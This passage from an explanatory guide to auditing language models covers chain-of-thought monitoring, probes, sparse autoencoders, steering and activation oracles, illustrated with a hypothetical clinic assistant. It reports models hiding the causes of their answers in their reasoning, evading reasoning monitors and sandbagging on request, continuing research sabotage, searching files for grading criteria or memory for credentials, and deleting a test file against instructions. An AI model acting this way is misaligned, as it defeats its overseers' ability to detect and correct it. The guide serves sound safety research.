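Confounds can be less obvious than a changed leaflet. An auditor who rewrites "chest feels funny, prob that curry" as "I have an unusual sensation in my chest" removes the mention of curry but also makes the message longer and more formal. A control edit can help. The auditor makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing "since I climbed" with "after I climbed", and measures how much the rate changes. If harmless rewording shifts the rate by 20 points, a 20-point shift after the edit of interest is not evidence that the edited content mattered.

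Single edits can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose the probability of ambulance advice were 0.9 with either the tight chest or the heavy arm and 0.1 with neither. Deleting one phrase at a time would have no effect, which would suggest that neither mattered, but deleting both would lower the probability to 0.1. Shapley values would also detect the phrases' influence, giving each a score of 0.4, which is a good reason to use attributions to choose which edits to try.

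If an auditor tries 20 edits that have no real effect, on average one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The auditor should therefore repeat any promising result with fresh replies. They should also check that an explanation holds for other messages before treating it as more than an account of one reply. If the heartburn leaflet is the cause, supplying it should worsen the advice for other patients with chest pain.

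Prompt edits work well when the auditor has a message that often provokes the behaviour. Rare failures require many more replies. If a message got a bad reply 0.5% of the time, the auditor would need about 9,400 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting an edit that halved the rate. Like other paired tests, prompt edits miss causes that nobody has thought of.

### What models leave out of their reasoning

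A chain of thought often includes a reason that the auditor had not considered, but it may not be the real reason for the answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to the prompt, select the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, they gave the model several solved examples and reordered the options so that the correct answer was always "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer. When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations that the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

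Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to. Later models were trained to reason at length before answering, which might have made their reasoning more faithful. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. This was an improvement on one in 426, but a reader would still have missed the cause in most cases. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than the faithful reasoning, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

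The team also trained models in six artificial settings where choosing a hinted wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

The clinic's auditor could run the same test with a sentence real patients might write, "I'm sure it's only indigestion." Suppose adding it changes the advice from right to wrong in 60 of 500 emergency messages, while running the original messages again does so in 10. About 50 of the changes are then due to the sentence. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction for answers that change by chance. If the reasoning mentions the patient's opinion in 15 of those 50 cases, an auditor who relied on the reasoning would learn the cause of 30% of these failures.

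An auditor who can edit the chain of thought can also test whether the model uses it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the final answer changed. It often changed on some tasks but rarely on others, where the models seem to have had little need of the reasoning they wrote. A changed answer shows that the written reasoning mattered, but not that it was complete.

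### Why reasoning is still worth monitoring

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from several AI companies and research organisations argued that developers should monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Part of their case is that a model can do only limited computation each time it runs through its layers. On a hard enough task, it has to write down intermediate steps and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. A plan that takes many steps, such as sabotaging software without breaking its tests, should therefore leave traces in the text.

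Planted hints are a harsh test by this standard, because a model can copy a suggested answer without writing out any steps. Monitoring also requires only enough evidence to tell bad behaviour from good, which is a lower bar than a faithful explanation. This property is called monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it works as intended.

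*Monitoring Monitorability* provides a way to measure it. A second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, and the researchers compare its answers with the truth. The questions are of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** did a planted change, such as a hint, influence the answer?
- **Process:** which steps did the model take on a problem with few possible solutions?
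- **Outcome:** does the output have some measurable property, such as code that cheats on its tests?

The score multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by its specificity, so a monitor that correctly flags 80% of problem cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In practical settings, monitors given the model's reasoning did better than monitors given only its actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that asking the model follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, improved the results.

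Reasoning can even show what a model is doing more accurately than the answer that follows it. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to continue work that already included small acts of research sabotage. A late version continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did so, it was much more likely than other models to give outputs that didn't match its reasoning, a mismatch that an auditor reading only the outputs would have missed.

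*Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warned that the opportunity might not last. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares the concern but accepts that rewarding good reasoning steps could be worth some loss of monitorability, because it might make a model safer.

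### More reasoning goes unwritten

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models could rarely shape their written reasoning on request, which suggested that they would also struggle to hide things in it. Six months later, this finding no longer held for the company's best model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which users told models how to reason, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. In one example, researchers asked a question about a historical official and told the models to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

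In that example, Astra both controlled what it wrote and found the answer without writing any relevant reasoning. UK AISI measured the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, using competition mathematics problems graded by how long they take people. Astra solved about 50% of problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems that take people 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

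Astra's reasoning was also less informative when nobody asked it to hide anything. It scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but it remained on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". There, a planted change shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This repeats the planted-hint failure in a setting close to the clinic's. Oddly, Astra's final answers there acknowledged the planted change more often than its predecessor's did, so an auditor should compare the answer with the reasoning and not assume that the reasoning reveals more.

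The researchers instructed Astra to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt said that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. In another test, the researchers told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

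Astra could not hide everything. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematical problems while writing software. It could not solve these problems without written reasoning, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Such a monitor also caught every attack on the decoy system. Most of the evasion happened because researchers asked for it, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. The results show that Astra can evade a monitor of its reasoning, but are much weaker evidence that it would choose to.

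The reassuring evidence is less relevant to the clinic, because recognising that chest pain might be an emergency takes no long calculation. A capable model could make that decision, rightly or wrongly, without writing any useful reasoning. The clinic may also not receive the raw reasoning, since developers often supply only a summary. Summaries can be missing too, and UK AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An auditor should therefore count how many replies come with any reasoning before drawing conclusions from those that do.

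*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The figure counts these transcripts whether or not the model wrote about being tested, so it does not measure how often the awareness went unwritten. It does show that internal readings can reveal influences on an answer that an auditor would otherwise discover only if the model mentioned them. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

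Other evidence suggests the trend extends beyond one model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from UK AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes and reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, as can models with certain architecture changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities, working without written reasoning and controlling it, imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. draganover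 (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. The training uses no monitor that the model could learn to fool. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. Nobody has shown that it would work on a model like Astra. A clinic that rents its model could not apply the method, but it could choose a smaller model and let it reason for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this can match a larger model's ability and be easier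 to monitor, though it takes more computation. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations and so don't depend on what the model writes.

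## Probes, feature dictionaries and steering

A model's activations are lists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, which an auditor has to interpret. A probe searches these lists for one concept the auditor chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into a dictionary of many possible concepts. Steering changes the numbers while the model runs, to test whether they affect its behaviour. All these tools require white-box access, so the hypothetical clinic's auditor would need the developer's help.

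### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, the auditor collects messages of two known kinds, such as emergencies and ordinary questions. The auditor runs the model on them, records one layer's activation for the last token of each message, and fits a simple classifier to the results. The simplest classifier uses the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (average *a*(*x*) for emergencies) − (average *a*(*x*) for ordinary questions)

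*u* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

*s*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) · *u*

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation for message *x*, ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, and *s*(*x*) is a score that the auditor compares with a threshold. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 3) for emergencies and (1, −1) for ordinary questions. The difference *v* is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2, and the threshold halfway between them is 2.3. A new message with the activation (2, 2) scores 2.8, so the probe classifies it as an emergency. Many researchers instead use logistic regression to find the direction that best separates the examples.

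Such a probe could help explain the invented clinic's antacid failure. If it detected an emergency while the assistant was recommending an antacid, the model probably had the information it needed, and the auditor would first suspect the rule about leaflets rather than a gap in the model's medical knowledge. But a probe only shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

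Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, searched for test awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. Using six datasets, they trained one probe per dataset at each of the model's 80 layers, 480 in total. The whole project took about 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

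The probe the researchers chose for further work came from "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was undergoing an evaluation. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.517 for random directions. The probe's score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best layer. When they applied the probe to four existing tests of deception, it classified 37% of the prompts in one as test-like, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. An auditor could run the same check on a draft test and rewrite the prompts that score highest.

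### Labels that match a surface cue

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it could also score real users' maths questions as test-like. Devbunova (2026) examined this problem in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The standard way to train a test-awareness probe is to compare exam questions with real users' chats, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova trained one probe this way and a second on paired data, in which both tests and real requests appeared in both layouts.

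| Prompts | Standard probe: share classified as tests | Paired probe: share classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests laid out as exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in a conversational style | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests in a conversational style | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise exam layout. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone, without that layout, had almost no effect on it. Paired training greatly reduced this reliance on layout, but the conversational "tests" all came from one collection of dialogues, which the paired probe may partly have learned to recognise.

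The clinic's auditor could easily make the same mistake. If the emergency messages came from a textbook and the ordinary ones from the clinic's logs, a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting textbook prose. To avoid this, the auditor should take both kinds of message from both sources.

Good separation also doesn't guarantee that a probe tracks what the model will say. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built test-awareness probes for six models from just 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, every probe had an AUROC above 0.7. But the correlation between a probe's score and whether the model mentioned being tested never reached 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. The probes may have detected awareness that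 the models didn't express, or something else.

### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than test awareness, because researchers need examples in which they know the model is deceiving someone. The easy way to get them is to tell the model to deceive, but a detector that recognises instructed deception may miss deception without an instruction. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. For uninstructed deception, which auditors most need to find, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test replies were uninstructed, so a single score for all the replies would have hidden most of the failure.

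von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what eight earlier truth and deception probes had learned. They built tests in which truth conflicted with some other property. In one, the model had to work out 7 + 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect obedience would therefore rate the wrong answer as more truthful. In the other tests, earlier examples made false answers more likely, or the model played a character who privately believed something false. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three after the team trained it on elementary facts that included answers conflicting with instructions.

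A probe can score perfectly on held-out examples and still have this problem if the same two properties also coincide in those examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares two probes that both separated true from false perfectly when the true answer was also the one the prompt asked for. On new trials where the true answer was not the one requested, one probe scored 0.986 and the other scored 0.080, which means the second nearly always ranked the lie above the truth.

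Some probes do generalise well. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on a different kind of falsehood detected politically motivated falsehoods with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. The same probes reached only 0.63 on a model designed to underperform at mathematics. An auditor therefore needs to test a probe on known cases of the behaviour in question, but there may be very few known cases of spontaneous deception.

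### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a concept that the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary of directions, called features. For an activation *a*, it computes

*f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>e</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>e</sub>)

*â* = *W*<sub>d</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>d</sub>

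and training chooses the weights *W* and offsets *b* to minimise

‖*a* − *â*‖<sup>2</sup> + λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*f*<sub>*i*</sub>|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of one feature, the corresponding column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is that feature's direction, and *â* is the rebuilt activation. The first part of the objective penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, and a larger λ gives fewer features but a less accurate rebuilt activation.

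The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If a single feature with a direction of length one has a true strength of 4, the objective becomes (4 − *f*)<sup>2</sup> + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE's estimate is 3.5. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduce this error by applying the penalty to the choice of features and not to their strengths.

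The features have no names at first, so a researcher or another model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly, checks which tokens the feature makes more likely, and proposes a label. The label can suggest more than the evidence supports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a training task in which the model was supposed to delete some files but had no tool to do so, and emptied them instead. As it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The model's activations resembled those it has when processing passages about guilt, but this is much weaker evidence that it felt guilty than the label suggests.

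Anthropic used features to search for misbehaviour during the training of Mythos Preview. Its researchers found features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. Software flagged a transcript if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. One flagged transcript showed the model searching a computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score. If the invented clinic's conversations resembled the reference set, the same threshold would flag about 2,000 of them a month for each feature, so most of the work would be sorting them.

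Auditors can also use features to compare versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that features related to fictional AIs became less active on some misbehaviour tests during training, which suggests that the model associated those tests less with science fiction. The same kind of comparison had shown a large rise in test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A dictionary can miss a concept. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify any. A tool that translates activations into text suggested the model was thinking about how it would be graded, but no feature for this was active. Anthropic suspects its SAE was too small to have learned one. The SAE also covered only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. An inactive or missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

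### SAEs against simpler methods

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not in the training data. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team moved much of its effort to other research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion. SAEs sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement.

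These results matter to an auditor because SAEs are also far more expensive than linear probes. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models because the cost of training a full set was holding back researchers outside industry. An auditor who already has labelled examples should start with a linear probe.

Researchers had given the probes labels for the right concept, so the comparison is less decisive when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Even then, the evidence for SAEs is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods did about as well at spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, two tasks that had seemed to favour SAEs.

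### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how active features may have led to the model's answer, which a list of those features does not. To build one, researchers approximate the model with a network of features, then estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. In the simplest version, the contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* is *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub>, where *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the strength of feature *i* and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of the connection between them. Researchers then remove the small contributions so that a person can read the graph.

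Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate an odd failure in Opus 4.6. During training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, then wrote 48. The graph traced "48" back to a feature labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, and the model was rewarded for giving it, so it had probably memorised it. Few auditors will have such a clear record to check a graph against. Graphs also omit anything missing from the feature dictionary, and each one explains only one answer.

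### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The auditor takes the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, as for a probe, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

*a*′ = *a* + α*mu*

*u* is the direction, *m* is the average length of an activation, and α is the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. In the two-number example, subtracting one unit of (0.6, 0.8) changes the activation from (2, 2) to (1.4, 1.2) and lowers its score from 2.8 to 1.8, below the threshold for an emergency. If the assistant then stopped advising an ambulance, the auditor would have evidence that the direction influences the advice. The probe alone could not provide that evidence.

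The calculation takes little computing power, but the auditor has to repeat the behavioural tests for every direction and every strength. Steering can also reveal effects that a probe's scores would not predict. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the "evaluation" side of the direction, and the models' average score for mentioning a test rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The same directions had barely predicted such mentions in normal use.

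### Suppressing the sense of being tested

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test should behave worse when steering suppresses that recognition. Anthropic has used this idea since 2025, when its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included a section on it. For Opus 4.6, the researchers recorded activations for pairs of prompts such as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and "an AI having a conversation with a user". They subtracted the difference from the model's activations during automated audits similar to Petri's. As a control, they also subtracted differences from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

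| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview (an early version) |
|---|---|---|
| Directions subtracted | Four, including testing against conversation and fiction against reality | Three: recognising a test, being monitored, and acting differently when observed |
| Directions that clearly increased misaligned behaviour | One, testing against conversation | All three |
| Largest increases | Helping users with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |
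| Steered model compared with other models as released | Worse than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, better than Sonnet 4.5 | Better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

Anthropic describes the increases as moderate. Both models also mentioned less often that they were being tested. In Mythos Preview, average scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

When Opus 4.6 was steered in several other tests, its rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero, as did its scores for flattering users and helping to deceive them. Its accuracy on biology questions did not change significantly either, so Anthropic found no sign that the model had been hiding biology knowledge.

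The steering did not fully work, which makes the near-zero results less reassuring. On the blackmail test, it almost eliminated written mentions of being tested. Anthropic also looked for unwritten awareness, using a tool that translates activations into text, and found that steering had reduced it substantially but that the rate was still fairly high. Opus 4.6 may have refrained from blackmail partly because it still recognised the test.

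The increase in misuse has two plausible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than ordinary tests suggest. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users, and steering removed a useful defence. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, suggests that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out. One way would be to replay real attempts at misuse with and without steering. If the model normally refused them but complied when steered, the second explanation would become more likely.

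### When steering damages the model

Stronger steering might have removed the remaining awareness, but strong steering also makes a model malfunction. Anthropic set the strength at 0.1 because this was about the highest value that kept garbled or otherwise unusual outputs to a negligible level. On this scale, 1.0 would match the average length of an activation in the middle layer. One of the models Heidari and colleagues tested returned empty replies at some combinations of strength and layer, and they left those cases out of their averages.

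Damage from steering can look like misalignment, because a model that has become slightly worse at understanding requests will miss some harmful ones and comply. Two of Anthropic's results count against this explanation for Opus 4.6. The random directions had much smaller effects on behaviour, and the model answered biology questions as well as before. Steering could still have damaged a narrower skill, such as recognising suspicious requests.

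Sentences about trains may also be too bland to serve as a control. In a separate experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic replayed coding sessions in which the model had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. None of these concepts is obviously connected to deleting files, so a change in behaviour after steering doesn't prove that the named concept was responsible in the way its label suggests.

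Steering a feature in only one direction can mislead an auditor about what it does. In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching, as expected, and the model tried ordinary methods instead. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. An auditor who had only added the feature might have concluded that it prevents risky behaviour.

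Suppose the invented clinic's auditor tests 3,000 emergency messages and finds 3 failures, then subtracts a test-awareness direction and finds 15 failures on the same messages. The assistant may perform better when it recognises a test, or the steering may have impaired it in some other way. To check, the auditor can subtract random directions of the same length. If these produce 12 failures on average, most of the increase comes from disturbing the model, and the remaining difference of 3 could easily be chance. If they produce only 3, the auditor should repeat the experiment on real patients' messages from the logs, which the model is much less likely to mistake for a test. A similar increase there would suggest that steering had made the assistant worse at recognising emergencies, whether or not it thought someone was testing it.

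## Translating internal activity into text

A probe gives an auditor a score, and a sparse autoencoder gives a list of features that someone still has to label. Two newer tools produce sentences. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the user seems to be in danger. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Both tools are language models, so they can write fluent sentences that are false.

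### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept activations as part of their input. The auditor first runs the target, the model under audit, on a message and records some of its activations. The auditor then writes a question with a placeholder for each activation, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Does this user need an ambulance?" As the oracle processes each placeholder, the software adds a recorded activation to the oracle's own:

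*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *h* is the oracle's activation at the placeholder and *v* is the recorded activation. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so activations from any layer enter the oracle at a comparable strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the target had a system prompt, such as one telling it to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about the assistant's manner. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text.

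The harder test was whether an oracle could identify a secret word that appeared nowhere in the text. It used 20 models, each trained to hint at such a word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading a model's internals.

Tests like this are necessary because an oracle can answer correctly through text inversion, reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Suppose the auditor of the invented clinic assistant asks an oracle whether the model recognised an emergency. The oracle might recover the words "chest" and "arm" from the activations and infer the emergency itself. Its "yes" would then reflect its own medical knowledge, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether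 the assistant had recognised the emergency.

The oracles trained by Karvonen and colleagues also frequently answer when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the questions moved the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle gave a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks. An auditor should therefore settle the wording of the questions before seeing any answers, and include some questions whose true answer is known to be "no".

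### Verbaliser and reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built the natural language autoencoder to work without questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English.

It has two parts, both made from copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation *z*. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads *z* and produces an estimate *R*(*z*) of the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

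*L* = E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖<sup>2</sup> ]

The reconstructor learns by regression to bring *R*(*z*) closer to *h*. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for explanations that give a smaller reconstruction error.

The team reports success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − *L* / E[ ‖*h* − *h̄*‖<sup>2</sup> ]

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

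Plain copies of the target write nonsense at first because they have never processed an activation in place of a token. The team therefore gives both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and the team trains both parts on these lists paired with the real activations. The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the text readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

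### Accurate reconstruction from false text

The loss compares one activation with another, not the text with the facts, so it does not force the text to be true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users still treat the reconstruction score as their main test of an explanation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can pick out an activation while being wrong about what it does. For example, an explanation might link an activation to words such as "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might be able to rebuild the activation from the apologetic words alone. Replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

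*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the summer of 2026, found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even when almost none of the claims in its explanations are plausible. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had a normal warm start, and for the other they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start text false. After training, the two had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and 0.68. Claude judged the claims in their explanations against the source texts and found 7.6% plausible for the normal autoencoder and 0.7% for the other. One likely reason for the similar FVEs is that even the false explanations usually quoted the last token correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the paragraph about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

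Claims are more accurate for larger models. In the same study, claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 are accurate 64% of the time when they are about the theme of a text, 28% when they are about a named person or thing, and 24% when they are about a detail. Its FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of the less accurate autoencoder.

The explanations can still be informative. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. But when a separate model was given only an explanation, it picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When the team retrained autoencoders for three models, unsupported claims and bad writing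 increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the two studies disagree about the trend, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can fail to reward true information. If activations have length one, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve after reading *z* is

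2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

where μ(*z*) is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the best possible error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser earns nothing for it. The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up with the help of the text. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, "horizontal" settles the matter. In tests on three models, this kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. It still rewards text for predicting activations, whether or not the text is true.

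A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a model check claims against the source text during a short final stage of training, which made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The check also covers only claims about the source text, so it can't verify claims about the target's reasoning, which is usually what an auditor wants to know about.

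### English prompts answered in Russian

Because of these problems, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the text to generate hypotheses and then test them by other means. They look for themes more than single claims. They also trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens, because true claims about the source text tend to recur more than false ones.

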